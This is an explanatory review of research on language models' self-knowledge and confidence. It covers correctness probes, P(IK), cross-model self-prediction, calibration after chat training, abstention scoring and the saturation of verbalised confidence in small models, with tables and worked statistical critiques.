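The text classifier's failure on arithmetic suggests that visible difficulty doesn't explain everything. A sum's difficulty is visible in its text, but a classifier trained only on trivia has not learned to use it. The probe's direction did carry over to arithmetic, so activations seem to represent the difficulty of trivia questions and sums in a partly shared way.

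Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well on GSM8K. The activations therefore contain a signal about success in mathematics, but it lies along a different direction from the one for trivia. Directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, though those for cities and notable people were a partial exception. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that some probes pick up clues specific to one dataset. Retraining a probe takes relatively few labelled questions. On TriviaQA, 160 gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of nearly 50,000.

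A change in writing style alone can also affect a probe's performance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) took probes trained on textbook-style medical questions and tested them on other styles of writing. Averaged over styles, the probe's AUROC was higher than P(True)'s by 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 on Gemma-3-4B, but the two were about level on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On those two larger models, the probe's AUROC also varied more with style than P(True)'s did (0.095 against 0.063), and the probe's remaining advantage was that it doesn't need an answer.

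### Mathematics, code and longer reasoning

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and programming. With greedy decoding, linear probes for three Qwen models reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.84, averaged over three mathematics datasets that included GSM8K. These averages are well above the AUROCs of trivia-trained probes on GSM8K, though the models and datasets differ.

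Predictions of success were worse for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering and has three settings for reasoning effort. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and scored the most common one. From low to high effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

A more flexible, non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the signal remained but had become harder for a linear probe to read. The non-linear probe had no such advantage in a second test, where the probes predicted the share of attempts that would succeed on about 4,000 competition problems. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success fell from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear probe and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the non-linear one.

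One plausible cause is that the probe takes its reading before the model starts reasoning. When the reasoning is longer, the result depends more on steps the model hasn't written yet.

### Self-knowledge or difficulty

A predictor could do well on all these tests by learning which questions are hard in general. Such a predictor would still be useful, but it wouldn't show that a model has special access to its own knowledge.

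Kadavath and colleagues saw this problem and compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and different training text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and model B on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers then trained each model to predict P(IK) from its own TriviaQA results, and looked at the test questions that only one model answered correctly. On the 650 questions that only A got right, the mean P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B.

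If P(IK) measured only shared difficulty, both models would give the higher mean to the same set of questions. Each model instead gave the higher mean to its own set, by about 0.06, so P(IK) also reflects something specific to the model. The gap is small, though, and each predictor was trained on its own model's record, so it could have learned which topics that model does well on without using any of the model's knowledge.

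The evidence from hints also leaves open whether P(IK) measures more than a problem's difficulty. P(IK) rose on GSM8K problems as the researchers showed the model more of a worked solution. It rose less for hints that led to a wrong answer, and fell when the hint belonged to another problem. A measure of difficulty alone could change the same way, because a good hint makes a problem easier for anyone.

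### Predictors built on another model

A better test keeps one model's results fixed and changes which model is trained to predict them. Kadavath and colleagues trained both A and B to predict A's results, and did the same for B's results. Xiao and colleagues later ran the equivalent experiment on MMLU with other pairs of models, again showing the predictor only the question. They note that earlier work, such as that of Kapoor and colleagues (2024), had mostly fine-tuned a model to judge its own answers, so it couldn't show whether another model would do as well.

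| Study and dataset | Model whose success is predicted | AUROC, predictor built on the same model | AUROC, predictor built on the other model in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, TriviaQA | A (12B) | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| | B (12B) | 0.872 | 0.846 |
| Xiao and colleagues, MMLU | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Xiao and colleagues, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 |
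| | Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Xiao and colleagues, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 |

In every pair, one model gains from predicting itself and the other gains nothing or loses, as one would expect if one model were simply the better learner. Averaging the two differences within each pair cancels out any such general advantage. This leaves an advantage for self-prediction of between 0.005 and 0.013 in AUROC across all four pairs, but with about 3,500 test questions in the MMLU experiments, differences this small could be chance. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, which is the right conclusion for anyone building a predictor.

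Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. In their data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma's activations can therefore usually predict whether Llama will succeed by predicting whether Gemma will.

To avoid this problem, they trained linear probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where the two models had opposite results. Retraining only on those questions would have made the test invalid, because one model's label is always the opposite of the other's. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and later added Qwen3-32B.

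On the full test sets, only Gemma's probe beat the best probe from another model, and only on factual questions. On the disagreements, a model's own activations gave a small advantage in nearly all the factual tests. On TriviaQA, this advantage averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers. It was near zero in the early layers and began at about the tenth to fifteenth layer, which would be consistent with the signal coming from the model's attempt to recall the fact. On mathematics there was no consistent advantage at any layer, and on GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, other models' activations usually predicted better.

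The paper reports a factual advantage of about 5%, meaning that the model's own activations close about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. The published differences imply that the models' own probes reached AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.61 on the TriviaQA disagreements, even at the best layer. So models do seem to have some self-knowledge about facts, but predictions that can rely only on that self-knowledge are barely better than guessing.

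Lugoloobi and colleagues had difficulty scores for their competition mathematics problems, based on the results of real students. Their probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than those scores did, so what is hard for the model differs from what is hard for a student. The results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest, however, that questions that are hard for one language model are largely hard for others too.

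### Clues in the wording

Even a comparison with another model's activations can miss a simpler explanation for a probe's score. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a test set that mixes easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The questions the model answers correctly are then almost the same as the questions about older facts, so a probe can score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper's remedy is to add obscure older facts that the model gets wrong, and to count only what a probe adds to a classifier that uses the question's year, topic, length and keywords.

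Simple features of the question can be strong baselines. In the experiments of Lugoloobi and colleagues, question length alone predicted Qwen2.5-1.5B's success in mathematics with an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.68 for the linear probe. The probe predicted success clearly better for most of their other models. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a model's activations from partway through its reply, before the model stated an answer. Token probabilities and features of the question together reached an AUROC of 0.681, and adding the activations raised this by only about 0.05. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested probes that used the finished answer, and ten surface features of the answer matched or beat them when both were tested on new data.

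Even a signal that carries over to new data may not be about correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether an answer is right from whether the model endorses it. The two usually agree, so a probe trained on correctness labels can learn either. When the two strongly disagreed, probes often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. In all four models tested, the part of the signal tied to endorsement carried over between mathematics and factual recall, but the part tied to correctness did not.

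These probes read answers rather than bare questions, but a question-only probe could easily have the same fault. It would then give a high score to a question on which the model holds a firm but mistaken belief. Ashuach and colleagues cite evidence for and against this. Chi and colleagues (2025) found that a model's internal states look the same whether it is recalling a false association or a true one. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that a model can represent the right answer internally and still write a wrong one.

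### Training a model to say whether it knows

Kadavath and colleagues had set aside the idea of having the model state in words whether it could answer. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) returned to it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked the model a TriviaQA question in one conversation and asked whether it knew the answer, yes or no, in another, so that it couldn't just approve what it had written. Their training method makes many slightly altered copies of the model and moves the weights towards the copies that earn the most reward. A copy earns one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no matches whether it answered correctly. If only the match had been rewarded, a copy could have earned full reward by answering every question wrongly and always saying "no".

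Their main measure is

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model outputs "yes, I know", and the false alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions for which it does. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A model scores zero if the two rates are equal.

How often a model's yes-or-no predictions match its results can be a very misleading measure here. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement of any model tested, 90.7%, but it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so saying "yes" every time would have produced higher agreement. Its published rates imply that it said "yes" to about 88% of the questions it got wrong. Its $d'$ was 0.68, the lowest of the three commercial models.

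Training raised the $d'$ of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.95 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best commercial model. All five open models improved. Before training, Qwen2.5 3B said "yes" to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. Afterwards, it said "yes" to about 71% and 31%. Training also raised its accuracy from 36% to 51%, so the sets of right and wrong answers differed before and after.

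A model could achieve much of this by learning to recognise hard trivia. To test for that, Park and colleagues first taught models a set of invented facts, then trained them on TriviaQA to say which answers they knew. The models became better at saying which of the invented facts they knew, although the TriviaQA training included no questions about them. General familiarity with a topic is a poor guide to whether a model knows an invented fact, so this improvement is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than the improvement on TriviaQA.

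## Fourteen chat models on five multiple-choice datasets

Most of the 2022 results came from base models, but most people use chat models. Plaut and colleagues tested fourteen chat models using the maximum softmax probability, the simplest token score, which needs no trained predictor and no extra computation. The probabilities were generally too high, but in the better models they still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well.

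### How chat training affects calibration

The best-known evidence that chat training harms calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They plot the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU against how often those options were right. The base model's probabilities matched the frequencies closely, but the match was much worse after post-training, which includes RLHF.

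Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B. RLHF generally raised the ECE and lowered the AUC. With probabilities estimated from ten sampled answers, the chat version's ECE was 0.151 on TriviaQA, 0.266 on SciQ (science exam questions) and 0.405 on TruthfulQA. Their AUC, unlike AUROC, also drops if a model gets fewer answers right, so the comparison doesn't show whether RLHF made the model's confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

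Both tests are old, but newer models show the same effect. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU. They also ran each chat model without its chat template, the layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. This separates the effect of chat training from that of the conversational format.

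| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat with template | ECE, base | ECE, chat without template | ECE, chat with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
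| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every chat model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base version. On average, chat training raised the ECE by 0.131, and the chat template raised it by another 0.027.

Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. With the template, its ECE (0.421) and its Brier score (0.416) both nearly equal its error rate of 0.419, which is what happens when a model gives almost every answer it picks a probability close to 1. (The paper describes both measures as covering all four options, but a Brier score that high is impossible on that definition at this accuracy, so the figures evidently refer to the chosen option.)

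The template matters more when the researcher asks the model to judge an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured P(True) for the same answer placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. On MMLU, P(True) averaged 0.158 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and ECE was 0.098 higher. GPT-5.2 had a smaller P(True) gap of 0.076 in the same direction. If sycophancy were the main cause, P(True) should have been higher for the user's answers. Presenting a model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, though it doesn't change the model itself.

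Chat training has several stages, and the damage to calibration seems to come mainly from those that use rewards or preferences. In the Mistral comparison described earlier, further training on example replies did little harm and preference training did a lot. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts this. Training on example replies still rewards a model for predicting text, which penalises badly calibrated probabilities. Reinforcement learning and preference training have other objectives, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models, which score replies during RLHF, often give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are right.

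*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tried to make a chat model's confidence reliable again through further training. It trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training ended with reinforcement learning, on the same data: one on example replies, one with more reinforcement learning and one on preferences. The copy trained on example replies reached an average AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.034. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by making the model more accurate, and preference training did much the same. The training data covered all seven benchmarks used in the test, so these figures may not carry over to new kinds of question.

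### The test by Plaut and colleagues

Plaut and colleagues used the five multiple-choice datasets from a public leaderboard for open models: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the ending that best continues a passage, and in WinoGrande it chooses which of two people or things fills a blank in a sentence. The researchers drew 6,000 questions from each of the three largest datasets and used all 2,590 from ARC-Challenge and all 817 from TruthfulQA.

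Twelve of the models were open and two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, were OpenAI's. Each model received every question twice, with differently worded instructions each time and no solved examples. The models produced 599,396 responses using greedy decoding. The wording of the instructions made no significant difference.

The researchers computed a separate AUROC for each combination of model, dataset and wording, 140 in all, and took unweighted averages. This keeps large datasets from dominating the averages and avoids pooling different datasets, though each MMLU figure still pools 57 subjects.

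A formatting fault initially inflated Falcon 7B's score. Many of its replies were only a full stop or an end-of-text marker. These replies were wrong and very easy to detect, so they made the model's confidence look informative. Plaut and colleagues fixed the replies by deleting a line break at the end of the prompt, a change they made only for this model.

### Results by model and dataset

The table gives AUROCs for the maximum softmax probability, averaged over the two wordings. The accuracy in the second column is averaged over all five datasets.

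| Model | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 0.889 | 0.883 | 0.852 | 0.872 | 0.777 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.897 | 0.816 | 0.835 | 0.798 | 0.740 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 0.851 | 0.766 | 0.805 | 0.731 | 0.634 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | 0.818 | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.678 | 0.569 |
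| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.713 | 0.721 | 0.559 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 | 0.707 | 0.737 | 0.660 | 0.677 | 0.592 |
| Yi 6B | 52.1% | 0.668 | 0.753 | 0.682 | 0.689 | 0.649 | 0.566 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 | 0.679 | 0.628 | 0.645 | 0.681 | 0.540 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 0.654 | 0.585 | 0.639 | 0.664 | 0.537 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.601 | 0.649 | 0.623 | 0.634 | 0.579 | 0.519 |
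| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 0.614 | 0.631 | 0.625 | 0.577 | 0.551 |
| Falcon 40B | 44.2% | 0.596 | 0.643 | 0.615 | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.512 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | 0.634 | 0.585 | 0.622 | 0.512 | 0.510 |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.595 | 0.498 |
| Mean AUROC of the 14 models | | | 0.719 | 0.678 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.579 |
| Mean accuracy of the 14 models | | | 69.5% | 58.3% | 54.4% | 45.8% | 59.3% |

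For the ten most accurate models, 99 of the 100 AUROCs were significantly better than chance ($p<10^{-4}$). For the other four, only 20 of 40 were. With thousands of questions per test, however, even a very weak signal can be significant. Mixtral's AUROC of 0.537 on WinoGrande was significant, but a ranking that close to chance has little practical use.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR have nearly the same accuracy, but their mean AUROCs are 0.757 and 0.599. So a model's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how far its token probabilities can be trusted, at least in the middle of the table. AUROC depends about as much on the dataset as on the model. Llama 3 8B scored 0.818 on ARC-Challenge and 0.569 on WinoGrande, with the same prompts and the same method of measuring confidence.

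Plaut and colleagues also tried the largest logit, the raw score before the softmax, as a measure of confidence for the twelve open models. It did worse than the probability for ten of them. The exceptions were Mixtral and SOLAR, and only SOLAR's gain was substantial (0.652 with the logit, 0.599 with the probability).

### WinoGrande and lucky guesses

WinoGrande had the lowest average AUROC, 0.579, although the models answered 59.3% of its questions correctly, slightly more than on HellaSwag. Plaut and colleagues therefore concluded that WinoGrande's questions are no harder to answer, but that it is harder to predict whether the answers are correct. They suggest that the questions are designed to trick models. In one example, Neil tells Craig that "he" must look after a child that day because one of them did it last time, and the model has to choose which man did it last time.

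But WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, compared with 25% on HellaSwag and MMLU, which have four. Several models scored barely above 50% on WinoGrande. Lucky guesses count as right answers, and no confidence signal can be used to distinguish them from unlucky ones.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among $m$ options. Its accuracy is then

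$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

Suppose also that its confidence is always higher when it knows than when it guesses. A share $k/a$ of its right answers then rank above every wrong one, and the remainder are level with the wrong ones on average, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2a}$$

At the average accuracies, this gives 0.88 on HellaSwag and 0.66 on WinoGrande, even though such a model's confidence always separates known answers from guesses. The difference is larger than the one Plaut and colleagues measured. Real models have partial knowledge, so the formula is only a rough guide. For example, Llama 2 70B scored 0.559 on WinoGrande, slightly above the formula's 0.54. Still, lucky guesses could account for much of WinoGrande's low AUROC without any special weakness in the models' confidence.

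GPT-4 Turbo fits this explanation. It answered 83.7% of the WinoGrande questions correctly, which means far fewer of its right answers can have been guesses. Its AUROC was 0.777. Plaut and colleagues take this as a sign that sufficiently capable models can overcome the difficulty.

### Correlations across models

Plaut and colleagues then compared the models by plotting each one's average accuracy against its average AUROC. The correlation across the fourteen models was $r=0.83$ ($p<0.001$). The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was $r=-0.21$ ($p=0.47$). They conclude that as chat models become more capable, their probabilities should get better at predicting correctness but not better calibrated.

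The 0.83 is a correlation across models, between how accurately a model answers and how well its confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. It is not the correlation between confidence and correctness, and it does not depend on how high the AUROCs are overall. If every AUROC were half as far above 0.5, GPT-4 Turbo's would drop to 0.678 and Llama 3 8B's to 0.606, but the correlation would still be 0.83.

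A correlation across answers would compare one model's confidence in each answer with whether that answer is correct. Plaut and colleagues don't report this, but one can estimate it by assuming that confidences in right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width. Under that assumption, an AUROC of 0.855 at 86.6% accuracy corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.45. Softmax probabilities bunch up near 1, so the true figure could be quite different, but there is no reason to expect it to be near 0.83.

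The correlation across models also depends heavily on the sample, falling to about 0.51 without the two most accurate models and the least accurate one. Guessing also accounts for part of it. A model that guesses every answer must have an AUROC near 0.5. For a model that always distinguishes knowledge from guesses, the formula above gives an AUROC of 0.75 at 40% accuracy and 0.96 at 80% on four-option questions. AUROC can therefore increase with accuracy even if models get no better at distinguishing knowledge from guesses. Guessing can't explain the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR, which are about equally accurate.

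The other correlation, $-0.21$, is weak evidence that calibration is unrelated to accuracy. With fourteen points, the usual 95% interval runs from about $-0.67$ to 0.36, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong tendency for more accurate models to be better calibrated. The models also come from only seven families, so the effective sample is smaller than fourteen.

Some tendency of this kind is expected because confidence can't exceed 1, so a consistently overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate. That limit is 0.134 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.709 for Falcon 7B. After accounting for this limit in their own comparison of models, Nakkiran and colleagues found little further relation between accuracy and calibration error.

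These results don't show how much ranking ability models lose in chat training. Plaut and colleagues conclude that chat training distorts the information in the probabilities without erasing it, which fits the 2022 finding that adjusting the temperature repaired calibration. But they tested only chat models, and the base versions might have had higher AUROCs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested both base and chat versions but don't report AUROC.

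### Abstaining with 20 marked questions

Plaut and colleagues tested whether the ranking was good enough to use by letting the models decline to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost $c$ points, with $c$ set to 1 or 2. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this makes guessing the better policy.

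If a model's probability $p$ of being right were well calibrated, it should answer whenever $p-c(1-p)$ is positive, which means whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The cut-off would be 1/2 for a one-point penalty and 2/3 for a two-point penalty. Chat models' probabilities are too high for these cut-offs to work reliably, so the researchers drew 20 questions with known answers, found the cut-off that scored best on them for each model, and applied it to the other questions. These are some of the results with the two-point penalty, in points per 100 questions.

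| Model | Score, answering everything | Score with abstention | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0 | 65.2 | 9.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 27.0 | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | −24.3 | 10.3 | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | −78.5 | −6.6 | 87.3% |
| Falcon 7B | −112.9 | −2.7 | 95.2% |

The models that gained the most still did worse than a model that declines every question, which would score 0. Falcon 7B improved by 110 points, but its score remained negative. Llama 2 7B and three others also improved but stayed below 0.

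GPT-3.5 Turbo raised its score by leaving most questions unanswered, including many it would have got right. Its figures imply that, out of 100 questions, it answered about 39 and got 35 of them right. If it had answered them all, it would have got 67 right and 33 wrong, so the cut-off removed about 29 wrong answers and about 32 right ones. This raises the score when a wrong answer loses two points, but lowers it when a wrong answer loses no more than a right answer earns. With the one-point penalty, the best models gained almost nothing. GPT-4 Turbo went from 73.3 to 73.6, and Llama 3 70B answered every question.

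Choosing the cut-off from twenty marked questions worked almost as well as using half the data, while using ten did much worse. Even twenty can give a poor cut-off. On ARC-Challenge with the one-point penalty, abstention lowered Mistral 7B's score from 41.9 to 35.2, because the model declined 40% of questions in a dataset where it was right 71% of the time.

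## Small open models whose verbalised confidence hardly varies

For most of the small models in the fourteen-model test, confidence was poor at separating correct multiple-choice answers from wrong ones. Several 2026 studies tested newer models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on open-ended questions. The probabilities of the answer tokens predicted correctness moderately well, but verbalised confidence predicted it badly, mainly because the models wrote nearly the same high number every time.

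### The log-probability of the answer

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four models on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. It measured confidence by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers exactly as the length-normalised token score does. The models did not have to state a confidence. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, and the results here are those first published in March 2026 for a temperature of 1.

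| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Accuracy, Natural Questions | AUROC, Natural Questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 60.0% | 0.752 | 28% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 54.3% | 0.838 | 22% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 0.843 | 14% | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 42.7% | 0.861 | 10% | 0.79 |

The AUROCs for Natural Questions are estimated from the accuracy in each quarter of the answers, sorted by confidence. They are probably about 0.02 too low, because the same calculation on TriviaQA gives values about 0.02 below the published AUROCs.

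The AUROCs of the two Llama 3 models, a base model and its chat version, differ by only 0.005 on TriviaQA. Chat training therefore seems to have barely reduced this model's ability to rank its answers. The fourteen-model test did not include a comparison of this kind.

All these figures are provisional because of how the answers were graded. Cacioli accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or almost exactly, character by character. Such a rule can reject a correct answer because it is written as a full sentence, so the log-probability may partly predict the answer's form rather than its correctness. In July 2026, Cacioli revised the paper and corrected biased answer labels.

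The correction could matter a good deal. In April, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the same Llama 3 chat model as the March study on 3,000 TriviaQA questions, with the same signal and temperature. The AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.71 in each of four subjects, far below the 0.838 found in March. Accuracy was about 68%, compared with 54% in March, which suggests that the two studies prompted the model or marked its answers differently.

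### Meta-d′ and its ratio to d′

The March study aimed to separate a model's skill at a task from its skill at judging its own answers. AUROC mixes the two. A model that is good at a task has more evidence about each answer, so its confidence can be more informative even if it uses that evidence no better than a weaker model does.

Psychologists handle this with meta-d′, a measure designed for tasks with two possible answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applies it to three large models. In one of the paper's tasks, the model decides whether a sentence expresses positive or negative sentiment. d′ measures skill at the task, and Park and colleagues applied it to a model's claims to know an answer. Here the hit rate is the share of positive sentences the model calls positive, and the false alarm rate is the share of negative sentences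 it calls positive. A hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

An ideal observer bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answer. For any d′, one can calculate how well this observer's confidence would separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer would have produced the confidence ratings that the model gave. If meta-d′ is 1.5 and d′ is 2, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.75, and the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones less well than the evidence behind them would allow. A ratio above 1 means that the confidence contains information that the answer did not use.

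In another of the Servajeans' tasks, the model had to detect whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. GPT-5 was much better at this than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral Medium, with a d′ more than twice that of either, but the differences in the ratio were too small to show that it was better at judging its answers.

Open trivia questions don't have two categories to tell apart, so Cacioli used right and wrong answers as the categories and the log-probability as the evidence. As a result, d′ already measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the ratio compares two summaries of the same log-probabilities. The TriviaQA results show this problem.

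| Model | Accuracy | d′ | Meta-d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 60.0% | 0.946 | 0.991 | 1.048 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 54.3% | 1.386 | 1.362 | 0.983 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 1.407 | 1.474 | 1.048 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 42.7% | 1.597 | 1.361 | 0.852 |

Mistral has the highest d′ and the lowest accuracy, so d′ can't be a measure of trivia skill. The July revision drops both meta-d′ and the ratio because they are undefined for open questions. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a framework that avoids the problem by converting multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones.

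The March version argued that users should prefer models with a higher ratio, because the more confident half of Gemma's answers was 77.4% correct, against 70.7% for Mistral. But Gemma was also more accurate overall. Keeping only the more confident half raised Gemma's accuracy by 17 percentage points and Mistral's by 28, so Mistral's log-probabilities were the more useful filter.

The ratio is also unstable under quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Cacioli tested Llama 3 8B on the same questions at roughly five bits per parameter and at sixteen. The ratio for arts and literature was 0.606 at the lower precision and 1.542 at the higher, which moved it from last of the four subjects to first. The order of the subjects by AUROC did not change.

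The paper attributes the reversal to quantisation. However, the order of the subjects also changed between the March and April studies when both used five bits. The ratio was 1.130 for arts and 0.788 for science in the March study, and 0.606 and 1.352 in the April study. So a new sample of questions may be enough to reverse the order. Some of the April d′ values were below 0.5, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any noise in it.

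### Near-maximum confidence under a plain request

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The figure comes from an experiment in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), in which seven chat models answered 524 TriviaQA questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the answers had a confidence of 95 or more, though the share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across models.

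The AUROC of this verbalised confidence ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B. Like the March figures, these predate the correction to the grading.

Cacioli also tried ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", in place of numbers. Five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, whereas all seven had answered between 59% and 76% correctly with numbers. Cacioli instructed the models to rate "the answer above" but not to answer the question, so they may have written only a rating. This test is therefore weak evidence about whether phrases work better than numbers.

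The study classifies all seven models' confidence as "Invalid". Its rule considers only whether each confidence is above or below 50%, and one way to fail is to have more than 95% of answers on the same side. The hypothetical model that gives 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong would also fail, despite its perfect AUROC. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), the AUROCs of "Invalid" models varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.231, compared with 0.048 for "Valid" models. The AUROC and the distribution of confidences are more informative than the label.

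### How ties pull AUROC towards 0.5

AUROC counts a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half a win. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and writes "95" after 95 of them and "50" after the other five. Suppose also that all five are wrong, which is the best case for the model's AUROC.

There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The five low-confidence answers account for 300 of these pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in every one. In the other 2,100 pairs both answers carry a 95. The AUROC is

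$$\frac{300+\tfrac12\times 2100}{2400}=0.5625$$

This is the highest AUROC possible for these answers with the five lower ratings, even if the model's activations distinguish every right answer from every wrong one. If three of those five answers were wrong and two were right, the AUROC would be only 0.52. Rescaling the ratings afterwards cannot break the ties between them.

Tied confidence scores lower AUROC most when a model is often wrong, as small models are. If the model had made only five mistakes in 100 answers, and had rated those five at 50 and the rest higher, its AUROC would be 1.

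Near-maximum ratings can still differ from one another, because 95 and 100 both count as near-maximum. In Cacioli's test, Gemma 3 4B gave a confidence of 95 or more to 97.7% of its answers and got 57.2% of the questions right. If all those high ratings had been the same number, its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.53. It was 0.554, so differences among the high ratings must have helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

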